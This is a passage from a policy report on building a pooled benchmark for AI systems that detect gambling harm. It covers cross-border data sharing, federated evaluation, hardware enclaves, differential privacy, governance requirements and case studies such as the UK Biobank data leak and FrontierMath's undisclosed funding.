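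Countries agreed on the codes but adopted them at different times. ISDA (2020), the trade association for derivatives firms, asked for better coordination because individual countries were still rewriting their reporting rules. The EU, Britain, Australia and Singapore moved to new reporting formats in 2024, and Hong Kong followed in September 2025.

#### What the repairs achieved

The FSB's members agreed to remove the legal barriers to reporting by June 2018 and to stop masking new trades by the end of that year. Where a law required a client's consent, they agreed to let clients give it once for all future trades with the same firm. The FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018) reports that 22 of the 25 member jurisdictions had done what the FSB asked on reporting by September 2018. Mexico still had a barrier that consent could not remove, and Saudi Arabia required its central bank's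 approval to report abroad. The FSB wanted China to clarify its rules because firms and officials gave different accounts of them.

The consent system had gaps because clients who no longer planned to trade had little reason to sign a form, and some governments and sovereign wealth funds refused consent. ISDA argued that having to ask for consent was itself a barrier, but the FSB accepted consent as sufficient. New permissions also did little for old trades. South Korea, for example, told the FSB that privacy law made it impossible to reveal names already masked.

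Masking typically affected 5% of trades or less, and masked trades tended to be smaller than average. At one repository, however, they made up 11% of equity derivatives by value. In the United States, masked trades made up 1.71% of new contracts and 0.11% of open ones. In Canada, they made up 3.20% of new contracts and 1.65% of open ones. The practice was therefore not simply fading as old contracts expired.

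Official figures may also have understated masking. The EU authorities reported a masking rate of 0%, because EU law did not permit masking. Yet firms told the FSB that they masked trades reported under EU rules because of legal barriers in 54 jurisdictions. A gambling pool could have the same problem if operators left out customers whose records they thought they could not export, without saying so. The pooling body should ask every operator how many customers it left out and why, and check the answer against the operator's total number of customers.

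Access improved too. The US Congress repealed the promise to cover legal costs in December 2015, although the derivatives regulator kept it in its own rules until June 2018. The EU stopped requiring an international agreement and instead required a Commission decision about the country concerned. But when the FSB asked repositories about foreign access in 2018, few said that any foreign authority was using direct access, and some said none had applied. One said it could connect a regulator from outside the EU within weeks of the necessary agreement, which suggests that the legal work took longer than the technical work.

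Governments have still not built the central system that the FSB preferred in 2014. The best-known global totals come from a survey by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. National authorities collect figures from large dealers in their own countries and send aggregates to the Bank, which removes double counting. The survey measures the size of the market, but an authority cannot use it to trace one company's debts across borders.

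The derivatives effort had advantages that a gambling benchmark would lack, including the support of heads of government, fixed deadlines and a body that published each country's progress. Most of the records also concerned companies rather than individuals. Removing most of the legal barriers to reporting still took nine years. A gambling institute planning to launch a pool in two or three years should probably start with a few countries whose laws already allow pooling.

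### What agreements between regulators permit

Regulators usually share information under a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what they will exchange and how they will protect it. Most of these memoranda are not legally binding and cannot override a national law that forbids a regulator to disclose records.

The best-known example among financial regulators is the multilateral memorandum of IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators. More than 120 authorities have signed it. A regulator investigating suspected insider trading can use it to ask a foreign counterpart for bank and brokerage records. The regulator has to describe the facts under investigation and explain why it needs the records. It may then use them for that purpose and related enforcement, but generally needs permission to use them for anything else or pass them on.

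This system suits individual investigations. If ANJ suspected someone of fixing matches through a Spanish betting account, it could ask Spain's regulator about that account under such an agreement. If ANJ instead requested six months of bets by every Spanish player to test an algorithm, it would have no suspect or offence to name. Spain's regulator would also have to justify sending so much personal data, most of it about people not suspected of anything.

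Some agreements cover whole databases. Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States, among others, have signed agreements with foreign authorities on sharing data from trade repositories. In 2017 China's central bank signed one with Hong Kong's. The Financial Stability Board treats the assurance of confidentiality as a normal condition of such access, and each authority gets the data it needs for its own mandate. A mandate to watch for risks to banks, for example, would not cover giving the records to a university.

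Sharing the data onward with researchers is difficult because the regulator that supplies it loses control of it. That regulator compelled companies to hand over the records and may have promised to use them only for supervision. If a foreign university leaked them, companies would blame the regulator that demanded them. Freedom-of-information laws in the receiving country could add to the risk of disclosure.

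Privacy law may require a further agreement. In 2019 European financial regulators negotiated an arrangement with their counterparts elsewhere so that they could keep sending personal data under their existing memoranda without breaching the GDPR. The arrangement limits how recipients may use or pass on the data, and includes safeguards for the people the data is about.

An agreement for testing AI would have to name evaluation as a purpose, describe the whole dataset instead of individual cases, and say which institute may receive it. Some countries would have to change their laws before their regulators could sign. Regulators could avoid most of these difficulties if each ran the same system on its own records and they exchanged only the scores.

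## How a system can be tested without moving the records

In federated evaluation, each data holder receives the AI system, tests it on site and sends back only the results. Regulators could use this method, or a group of operators could use it without a regulator. Most of the practical experience so far comes from hospitals.

### From a shared task to one set of results

MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, developed the MedPerf platform for this purpose with hospitals, universities and companies. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Most of the steps would also suit betting accounts.

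A committee first agrees on the task, the rule for labels and the measures of success. For player risk detection, it might ask systems to predict from 30 days of play which players will score 8 or more on the PGSI questionnaire. The committee then supplies three containers, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs to run on different computers. The first converts a site's records to the common format and checks them for errors. The second holds an example AI system whose layout developers can copy. The third compares a system's outputs with the labels and calculates the system's scores.

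A vendor puts its system in a container, and the committee confirms that it runs. Each site prepares its records, reviews the system for safety and tests it on them. The site can disconnect its computer from the network during the test so that the system can't send records out. A central server keeps track of the tests but never holds the records or the software. When a test ends, the site looks at the results and decides whether to upload them.

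Federated training is riskier than federated testing for the people in the records, because each site repeatedly sends back changes to the system's internal settings. Karargyris and colleagues note that test scores generally contain orders of magnitude less information than these changes.

The sites should send counts instead of percentages. The table shows a hypothetical system at two operators, one with 1,000 customers and the other with 5,000. The first four rows form a confusion matrix.

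| | Operator A | Operator B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| True cases missed | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Others flagged | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Others left unflagged | 870 | 4,380 | 5,250 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 96.7% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Precision | 75% | 5% | 16.7% |

Averaging the two precision figures gives 40%, but the correct figure is about 17%, because only 120 of the 720 flagged customers are true cases. Operator B flagged five times as many people as operator A, so its precision should count five times as much. Averaging the two sensitivity figures gives 75% instead of 80%, because it weights the operators equally even though operator A has two-thirds of the true cases. Adding the operators' counts before calculating the rates avoids both errors.

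AUC can't be calculated from these four counts alone, because it depends on how the system ranks players against one another. Each site can calculate its own AUC, which also stops a system from scoring well by recognising which site a record came from, as happened with the pooled chest X-rays.

### Forty-one systems at 32 hospitals

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge used MedPerf to test AI systems that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report on the 2022 round, which tested 41 systems at 32 institutions on six continents. Contributors from 17 countries supplied data, and the test set of 2,625 cases was more than four times the size of the central test set used in an earlier contest. Only five of the systems were new. The other 36 came from the earlier contest, and six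 of them beat the best new one.

The main measure was the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size. If an expert and a system each mark 100 points on a scan and 80 of them coincide, the score is 0.8. Two experts outlining the same tumour typically score about 0.83 against each other. The top-ranked system had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions but scored lower at others. It also failed on some individual patients, even at institutions that had contributed training data.

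The leading systems scored about the same at any given institution, but scores varied much more between institutions. If betting follows the same pattern, an operator choosing between good vendors would learn more from its own result than from the overall ranking. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that more recent MedPerf work found a model that was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another.

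Zenk and colleagues could not fully explain the weak results because they had little information about the patients and scanners at each site, which hospitals often withhold to protect privacy. A gambling benchmark could reduce this problem by having each operator return separate counts for groups such as new customers and slots players.

Setting up the software at every site took several weeks, and the organisers solved problems through log files, emails and video calls. Some hospitals' IT departments didn't allow Docker, a common type of container, so the organisers converted the entries to another type. Five institutions could still run only some of the systems, and several reported that converted entries didn't work with their graphics processors. Computing time was a smaller problem, since one processor could run all 41 systems on 100 patients in 86 hours.

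Karargyris and colleagues cite the challenge as evidence that MedPerf is user-friendly, though they report complaints about its documentation and error logs. Preparation was also slow for an alliance of four American cancer centres, which spent a year building a platform for federated training before trying it on eight projects, according to Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four.

The labels also contained errors. After the challenge, 16 institutions shared scans and outlines for 1,201 patients, and an organiser found major errors in 125 of the cases (10.4%), including empty outlines and duplicate scans. Removing these cases did not change the results significantly, but the organisers couldn't inspect the labels at the other 16 institutions in the same way.

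Comparing labels with a good system's output can reveal bad labels without anyone having to see them all. The fifth of cases on which an earlier contest's winner scored lowest contained 54.4% of the major errors. Operators could run this check themselves, but correcting only the labels that differ from one system's output would favour that system. The FeTS labels may already have had a similar bias, because experts at many sites produced them by correcting outlines drawn by earlier AI systems.

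### Who could cheat, and how

The gambling proposal describes four ways to enter a benchmark, which differ in who holds the test records and therefore in who has to trust whom.

| Entry | Who holds the test records | Who must trust whom | How a developer could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | Usually the developer | Readers trust the developer and the reviewers | Tune the system to the test records, or report only the best attempt |
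| Full code | The benchmark's owners | The developer trusts the owners with its trade secrets | Train on the same customers' records from another source |
| Predictions | The developer, without the labels | The owners trust the developer with the records and its account of how it made the predictions | Have staff judge the accounts, or work out the labels from repeated entries |
| Container | The benchmark's owners, or each operator | The developer trusts them not to copy its system, and they trust it not to hide harmful code | Enter a better system than the one it sells, or hide records in the output |

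Submitting predictions is a poor fit for sensitive accounts, because the developer has to receive the records. The developer could also uncover hidden labels by changing its prediction for one player, submitting again and checking whether the score rises. Repeating this for 1,540 players would reveal every label in at most 1,540 further entries. *MedBench v4* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese medical AI, makes this harder by randomising the test items and limiting how often developers can submit.

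A developer can also enter many versions of a system and publicise the luckiest. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which one AI company tested 27 private versions of its model on a public ranking and published the top scorer. Suppose 27 versions of a detection system each have a true sensitivity of 80% and are tested on 246 true cases. If chance affected each score independently, the best would be about 85%. The gain would be smaller if all the versions were tested on the same cases. A container doesn't prevent this, so the body has to limit entries and publish every result.

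Ghaharian and colleagues suggest badges for different levels of checking: bronze for predictions, silver for containers, and gold for full code with a published paper. But a gold entry tested on public records could be less reliable than a silver one tested on hidden records, because the gold entry's developer may have tuned it to the answers. The badge should therefore also show whether the developer could have seen the test set.

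Federated evaluation also gives operators chances to cheat. An operator could choose which customers to include or alter the counts before uploading them. An operator that built its own detection system has also seen the labels for its customers, so the body should score that system only at other operators. The FeTS organisers ran a reference system on sample cases at every site before the real test. This can catch a faulty installation but not an operator that later edits its results, so an auditor would have to repeat some of the tests.

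### Secure environments and hardware enclaves

A pooling body can instead keep the records in a secure processing environment, as the European Health Data Space requires. An approved user typically logs in remotely, and staff check any results before release. The user can examine the cases a system got wrong, which was often impossible in the FeTS challenge. But users can memorise or photograph what they see, and the facility's operators may be able to read everything in it.

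A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, reduces the need to trust whoever runs the computer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that an enclave protects data during processing, whereas ordinary encryption protects it in storage or in transit.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to create a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signature. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It then signs a digital fingerprint of the software inside, which is called attestation. A betting operator would compare this fingerprint with that of the software it had approved, and send its records only if the two matched. The vendor would make the same check before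 sending its AI system.

The privacy-software organisation OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test of GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of biology data. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Only 71 seconds of that went to moving the files and computing the result.

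In August 2026 Google announced a more demanding test of its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The outside evaluators, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and a research institute called AVERI, used prompts from MLCommons that no model had ever processed. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's internal numbers.

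The technical paper by Trask, Messing and colleagues is more cautious. The model depended on proprietary code that the team could not replace in time, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not have all the code inspected. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, and Google owned both the model and the cloud. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that use sensitive data, and plans to use the results to develop voluntary standards.

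MedPerf can now run in Google's enclaves too. For betting accounts, the operators' records would replace the secret prompts. However, sending encrypted records to an enclave in another country may still count as an export.

Someone who breaks into an enclave, or a dishonest company that hosts one, could still do damage in several ways:

- The host could tamper with the machine. Makers of cloud enclaves have given up some resistance to physical attack to keep them fast, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).
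- The host could learn something from the timing of the computation, even without reading the data.
- A thief who obtained the chip's secret numbers could imitate a genuine enclave and persuade operators to send it their records.
- An attacker could exploit a flaw in the approved software, because a matching fingerprint doesn't mean that the software is safe.
- Whoever started the enclave could switch it off and prevent the test from finishing.

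Unlike an evaluator's prompts, a customer's gambling history can't be replaced if it leaks. A body testing betting systems therefore needs stronger protection than the Google pilot had. It could start by using a host that has no stake in the result.

### How much noise protects one player

Even a count can expose someone. If an operator reports that the system correctly flagged 197 customers with gambling problems, then reports 196 after one customer withdraws, anyone who knows who withdrew can infer that the customer had a gambling problem.

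Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to each published number. One person's presence can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon=1$, the factor is about 2.7. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. Its standard deviation is

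$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon}$$

or about 1.4 people at $\varepsilon=1$.

The noise added to the count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. For 246 true cases, that is about 0.6 percentage points of sensitivity, much less than the sampling error of 2.6 points. For a subgroup with 10 true cases, it is 14 points. The noise stays within 3 people about 95% of the time, so a system that caught 8 of the 10 could appear to have caught anywhere from 5 to 11, even though the subgroup has only 10 cases. If ten operators each add noise before sending their counts, the standard deviation of the total noise rises to about 4.5 people, or 1.8 points for 246 cases.

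Repeated tests are a bigger problem for a benchmark, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. Testing 20 vendors at $\varepsilon=1$ each gives a total of 20, which guarantees almost no privacy. To keep the total at 1, each vendor's test could use only $\varepsilon=0.05$, and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 28 people, or 11.5 points for 246 true cases. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 2,800 cases. Other methods of accounting for repeated tests can reduce the noise somewhat.

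This protection covers individual customers, not operators. In the earlier data trust example, comparing two averages revealed that a system had caught only 62% of true cases at the operator that left. Suppose each operator had 100 true cases and the trustees added noise to both totals of caught cases at $\varepsilon=1$. Subtracting one total from the other would still give the departing operator's result, with an error whose standard deviation is only 2 percentage points. The trustees would therefore still need a rule against publishing both figures.

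### Synthetic accounts as a test set

A body could avoid many of these restrictions by giving developers synthetic accounts instead of real ones. Ghaharian and colleagues consider this a promising way to enlarge a benchmark, but warn that the results depend on the original data and the assumptions of the generating method. Synthetic accounts can also compromise privacy if the generator reproduces unusual customers too closely.

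In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2022), Georgi Ganev, Bristena Oprisanu and Emiliano De Cristofaro tested three generators that used differential privacy. Some made small groups larger than they were in the real data, and others made them smaller. In both cases, classification accuracy fell most for the small groups. These distortions could make a gambling benchmark's results misleading, because true cases are a small group and precision depends on their share of the population.

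A test set also has to rank systems correctly. James Jordon, Jinsung Yoon and Mihaela van der Schaar made this a criterion for synthetic data in *Measuring the Quality of Synthetic Data for Use in Competitions* (2018) and proposed checking whether algorithms rank the same way on synthetic and real records. No such comparison appears to have been published for player risk detection.

Synthetic records may well rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose one system catches 85% of real cases by noticing deposits made soon after losses, and another catches 80% using monthly totals. A generator that copied the totals but scrambled the order of events might leave the second system at 80% but reduce the first to 65%, putting the weaker system ahead. A body could privately test several systems on both real and synthetic records, but even if the rankings matched, the synthetic records might still misrank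 a new system that used different patterns.

Synthetic accounts are safer for trial runs. In the 2024 enclave pilot, researchers could write and test their code on invented data before running it on the protected files. A betting vendor could use synthetic accounts to fix its container before the real test, and the body would publish only the scores from real accounts.

### What operators still have to agree

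An operator that tests a vendor's system on its own computers doesn't have to give its customers' records to a rival or a foreign institute. But the test still uses personal data, so the operator needs a legal basis for it and remains responsible if the system leaks anything. Karargyris and colleagues say that technology should not fully replace legal obligations. Agreements to share hospital data often take several months to reach, and MedPerf aims to shorten that time with standard terms that, for example, forbid reverse engineering a model.

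Operators still have to make their records comparable. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that MedPerf relies on conversion software written for each benchmark and lacks a complete mapping between data formats. MLCommons found data preparation a major bottleneck in a later tumour study, which 51 institutions had joined by August 2024. It also worried that experts at different sites would label scans inconsistently, and is considering having a central group of experts label them remotely. Betting operators could have an outside institute run the questionnaire for all of them, so that every label comes from the same process.

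MedPerf has sites approve their own results before uploading them, which would be risky in gambling. In the data trust example, the operator with the 62% result could raise the published average from 80% to 82% by withholding it. Operators should therefore agree before the test that they can withhold a result only for a technical fault that an independent person has confirmed. The body should also publish how many results are missing and why.

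## What duties the pooling body takes on

Even if the records stay with the operators, someone has to choose which systems to test, check the results and decide what to publish. A customer or developer who distrusts those decisions needs to know what the pooling body has promised and who can enforce those promises.

### Fifteen minimum requirements

Paprica and colleagues offer the closest thing to a checklist of these duties. They expand an earlier Canadian list of 12 requirements to 15, which have since become part of a Canadian national standard.

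| Category | What the body must do |
|---|---|
| Legal (1) | Have legal authority for everything it does with the data, from collection to destruction |
| Governance (5) | State a purpose that explains why its work is necessary or beneficial; have a governing body that answers for its decisions; publish what it holds, who may use it and why; respect Indigenous peoples' rights over data about them; adapt to new risks and concerns |
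| Management (4) | Have policies for the whole life of the data; keep security measures up to date; assess risks continually; document the data well enough for others to find and use it |
| Data users (2) | Require privacy and security training before access; make users acknowledge that breaking the rules may have consequences |
| Stakeholders and the public (3) | Consult the organisations involved; consult members of the public; consult separately any group with a particular interest in a decision |

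The 23 organisations that tested the original 12 requirements each wrote down how they met them, which usually took a few days. Some answers were vague. Most organisations linked to their websites as proof of transparency without saying where the relevant information was. Some named a university or hospital board as the accountable body, although it had no obvious connection to decisions about data. All but one made users accept binding terms or planned to, but only a few stressed the consequences of breaking them.

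This test assessed only whether the requirements were clear, so it doesn't show whether organisations that meet them keep data safe. Most participants also came from public or non-profit bodies, so nobody yet knows how well the requirements suit a pool of competing companies.

### What a test of AI needs as well

The 15 requirements apply to any body that shares data about people. A body that also judges companies' products needs rules about fairness to those companies:

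- It keeps a hidden test set, records everyone who has seen it, and replaces it if it leaks or goes out of date.
- It gives every developer the same instructions, computing power and notice. An operator's own team shouldn't see the data format months before outside vendors do.
- It limits how often a developer can enter and publishes every result, so that nobody can enter 27 versions and advertise the luckiest.
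- It lets developers and operators respond before publication, and corrects its mistakes in public.

A right of reply can introduce errors. Suppose a system catches 187 of 246 true cases, a sensitivity of 76%. The developer can't see the hidden accounts, so it asks the body's staff to recheck the 59 cases its system missed, and they find that 12 of those people never had a gambling problem. Removing the 12 raises the score to 80%. But if the same share of the 187 cases the system caught is also mislabelled, removing those 38 as well returns the score to 76%. The developer has no reason to ask for a recheck of those cases. The staff should therefore recheck all the labels, or a random sample, and rescore every system they have tested.

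### How UK Biobank lost control of its data

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds health data on 500,000 volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010. They agreed that academic and commercial researchers anywhere in the world could use their data for health-related research in the public interest. This broad purpose has caused repeated disputes. Press reports about insurance companies' use of the data led 31 people to withdraw, and reports about researchers in China led another 166 to do so. *consolidated biobank questions* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, also alleges that the charity received family doctors' records in the 2010s without a legal basis. A pooling body with a narrower purpose, such as testing systems that detect gambling harm, would leave less room for dispute.

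The worst exposure began when approved institutions broke the rules. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data was on sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings, most of which offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, according to a report by the charity's Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026). Three appeared to offer individual participants' records, without names or addresses. In two of these cases, the institution said that someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's account. The charity believes that nobody bought the data, but it had to rely heavily on statements it couldn't verify.

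Since 2024 most researchers had been required to work in a secure environment, but they could still export their results, with no check on whether the files contained participants' records. The charity says it follows the Five Safes, a widely used framework covering data, projects, people, settings and outputs. But it had interpreted "safe outputs" as reviewing researchers' publications, which does not stop researchers from exporting those records.

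Older copies are harder to control. For 12 years researchers downloaded the data and promised to delete it at the end of their projects. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to do this, and around 700 have not confirmed deletion. The charity's contract lets it audit them and ban offenders, and Paprica and colleagues had cited that contract as an example of how to spell out consequences. But a penalty deters people only if they expect to get caught, and the independent expert who advised the committee thought the charity might never have noticed the listings without the tip-off. The original 12 requirements made users acknowledge that someone would monitor their use of the data. The revised list drops this wording because monitoring is "understood", according to the appendix *Organisations and initiatives that tested the min specs* (Paprica, Crichlow and colleagues, 2023). The UK Biobank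 case is a good reason to restore it.

The charity told the privacy regulator within three days and the government within six, but its full board learned of the problem only after a week. The charity began emailing participants after two weeks and sent the last letters on 7 May. Many had already heard the news from the media, which the report identifies as the main cause of their dissatisfaction. By 22 May, 158 people had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

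The report describes these failures openly, but the committee was not fully independent. One member chaired the data access committee. The secretary was the charity's general counsel, who had helped to manage the response and was among the executives the committee interviewed. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue more broadly from the case that oversight has to continue after a body grants access.

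UK Biobank closed its platform on 23 April and planned to reopen it in stages from September. Its chief executive told researchers in *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) that they will not be able to download results at first. Staff will then check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system should take over by early 2027. Only institutions that have completed their training and reports and deleted data from finished projects will regain access. This gives the charity some power over the 700 institutions, but none over those that no longer want access.

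The platform had not reopened by the end of September. On 22 October Collins said that an outside security company had approved it but that the charity still needed consent from the government and health-data bodies, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a briefing on 16 December about the "staged reopening". UK Biobank is not yet accepting applications for new projects.

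### FrontierMath and its undisclosed funder

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

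That line did not mention OpenAI's access to most of the problems and their solutions. This became widely known in January 2025, after someone complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that the institute should have been more open. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

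Later that month Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that it would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to make such arrangements public.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The public version of o3 solved only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but there were innocent explanations. OpenAI had released a different version from the one it tested the previous December, and the two tests used different sets of problems and probably different amounts of computing power. Outsiders would have accepted these explanations more easily if they had known about the funding from the start.

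Withholding 50 solutions can expose only blatant cheating. If a model can solve 25% of such problems, its scores on those 50 problems and the other 250 could differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance. A developer that gained five or ten points from seeing the answers would probably go undetected.

Disclosure also doesn't fix the unequal treatment, because OpenAI's competitors did not get the same problems and solutions. A body running a gambling benchmark could take a vendor's money if the contract gave the vendor no access to the test set and no say over publication. If the vendor insisted on access, the body could leave that vendor's systems out of any comparison. Having several funders would also make it easier for the body to refuse one.

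### What ASIAS could have shown before the Washington collision

A pooling body can protect its data and treat everyone fairly but still overlook a danger in its records. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in the United States exists to find such dangers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airline industry started it in 2007, and MITRE runs it. It combines voluntary safety reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, data from recorders on aircraft, and government records, including radar tracks.

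Several protections encourage people to contribute. MITRE removes the identities of airlines and crews from what it shares, and a board of FAA and industry representatives approves the studies. Federal rules limit public disclosure of voluntarily submitted safety information. The FAA also promises not to punish an airline based on its recorder data, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The airlines that have joined together operate nearly all US commercial flights.

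On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, then searched the records of earlier flights. Between October 2021 and December 2024 the airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. On 15,214 occasions a passenger plane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

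The NTSB also examined voluntary reports and FAA data from 2011 to 2024 and found that helicopters had set off passenger planes' collision-avoidance systems at least once a month.

After the crash, investigators counted 15,214 close encounters. The count does not mean that ASIAS had received 15,214 warnings, because most of the encounters may have seemed routine to the people involved. ASIAS held voluntary reports, recorder data and flight tracks, the kinds of data that could reveal the pattern. But the FAA also keeps tracks and controllers' reports outside ASIAS, so the NTSB's totals do not establish how many of the encounters an ASIAS analyst could have seen.

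In January 2026 the NTSB concluded that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route and the available data, and had not acted on earlier recommendations. It listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis between the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

An analyst can count close encounters at an airport without knowing which airline was involved, so the promises to airlines did not prevent anyone from finding the problem. But those promises only restrict what the FAA may do with the data. A pooling body also needs a rule that requires it to search for dangers and warn about them. The rule could specify who searches, how often, what result triggers a warning, and how soon the recipient must reply in writing. An unanswered warning should then go to someone with the power to act.

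### One developer's request

Suppose a vendor whose system already protects customers at three operators applies to have its latest version tested.

At UK Biobank, staff send unusual or contentious applications to an Access Sub-Committee. The Sub-Committee can refuse an application, but it gives its reasons and may suggest improvements, according to Yale School of Public Health's *UK Biobank* guide. A gambling body could use the same arrangement, as long as nobody with a stake in the vendor, its rivals or its customers votes. Someone who didn't take part in the decision should hear any appeal.

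As in the data trust example, the committee would check the purpose of the test and the version of the system. It would also check that the software is safe to run. It should not refuse a test because the vendor wants to make money. ICO's *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026) explains that British law now expressly recognises commercial work as scientific research if it can reasonably be described as scientific. A test would be harder to describe that way if the vendor could suppress a score it disliked, so the vendor agrees to publication before it sees any results.

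The body's staff run the system, and only they see the accounts. The vendor gets its full scores 30 days before the public results are released. Each operator that supplied records sees how the system performed on its own customers, and the public sees the combined sensitivity, specificity and precision.

The system catches 70% of true cases overall, but only 6 of the 30 among people under 25. Even allowing for the small sample, its sensitivity for that age group is probably between 10% and 37%. If the three operators have 50,000 customers under 25 and 16% of them have a gambling problem, the system would miss about 6,400 of those 8,000 people, compared with 2,400 if it worked as well for them as it does overall.

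The body could not justify waiting 30 days to tell the operators. It should warn all three and the vendor at once, so that the operators can have staff review younger customers' accounts. It should also tell the regulator if an operator does nothing. The vendor can still challenge the result before publication, and the body can confirm it on new records. A less extreme result would call for more caution. If the system had caught 17 of the 30, that could easily be chance, because among 20 groups of that size, one or two would score that low even if the system worked equally well for all.

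The test may also reveal that one operator had flagged customers as in danger but kept sending them bonuses. Reporting this could drive other operators away, so the contributors' agreement should specify when the body will report such conduct, just as the FAA's rules make an exception for deliberate acts. For example, the operator could have a week to show that it has helped those customers before the body informs the regulator.

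### Who can hold the body to these duties

| | Data trust | Research institute | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Can remove trustees who breach their fiduciary duty | Can enforce its contracts and data protection law | Can overturn unlawful decisions, but are reluctant to second-guess technical ones |
| Funders | Can stop paying, but can't direct the trustees | Can attach conditions or end a grant, and may want access in return | The government or a levy on operators usually pays |
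| Contributors | Can sue if they are beneficiaries or have a contract, or can let their licences expire | Can leave, and in PARTS can each veto a study | Can appeal, but can't leave without giving up their licences |
| Legislators | Can change the law, but have little day-to-day control | Can put pressure on it through publicly funded grants and data | Can question its leaders and change its powers and budget |

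A court is probably the slowest of these checks, since someone first has to discover the breach and pay for a case. An internal appeal is quicker but less independent, as at GISAID. A regulator answers to more institutions than a trust does, but it may be harder to challenge on a scientific question, such as whether it has chosen the right label.

UK Biobank is a charity with an independent board, but outsiders forced the biggest changes. The government asked it to shut the platform. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Commons that the sale listings were an "unacceptable abuse" of UK Biobank's data. UK Biobank has approval from an NHS research ethics committee, according to the Science Media Centre, but that committee heard about the incident two weeks after it began.

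Data suppliers had the most practical power. UK Biobank had agreed in 2025 that it would not get family doctors' records onto its platform until it could check what researchers took out. Its *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* makes health-data suppliers' approval a condition of reopening the platform. Operators in a voluntary gambling pool could demand similar safeguards, but they could also use that power to block an embarrassing result. Customers have no comparable bargaining power, so a pool that relies on contributors to police it should give customers seats on its board.

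The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), may help to standardise expectations of how organisations give approved users access to genomic data. It is based on the Five Safes framework, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). UK Biobank already claimed to follow that framework, so an outside inspector would need to check how a body applies it.

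### Paying for mistakes and closing down

Security costs more when a body gives many people access. UK Biobank estimates that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it wants an automated system. A gambling body that runs sealed systems and releases a few dozen numbers for each test could check those numbers with a very small team, but it would still need a reserve for emergencies. During its closure, UK Biobank has had to pay for storing researchers' data and for the computing jobs the closure interrupted.

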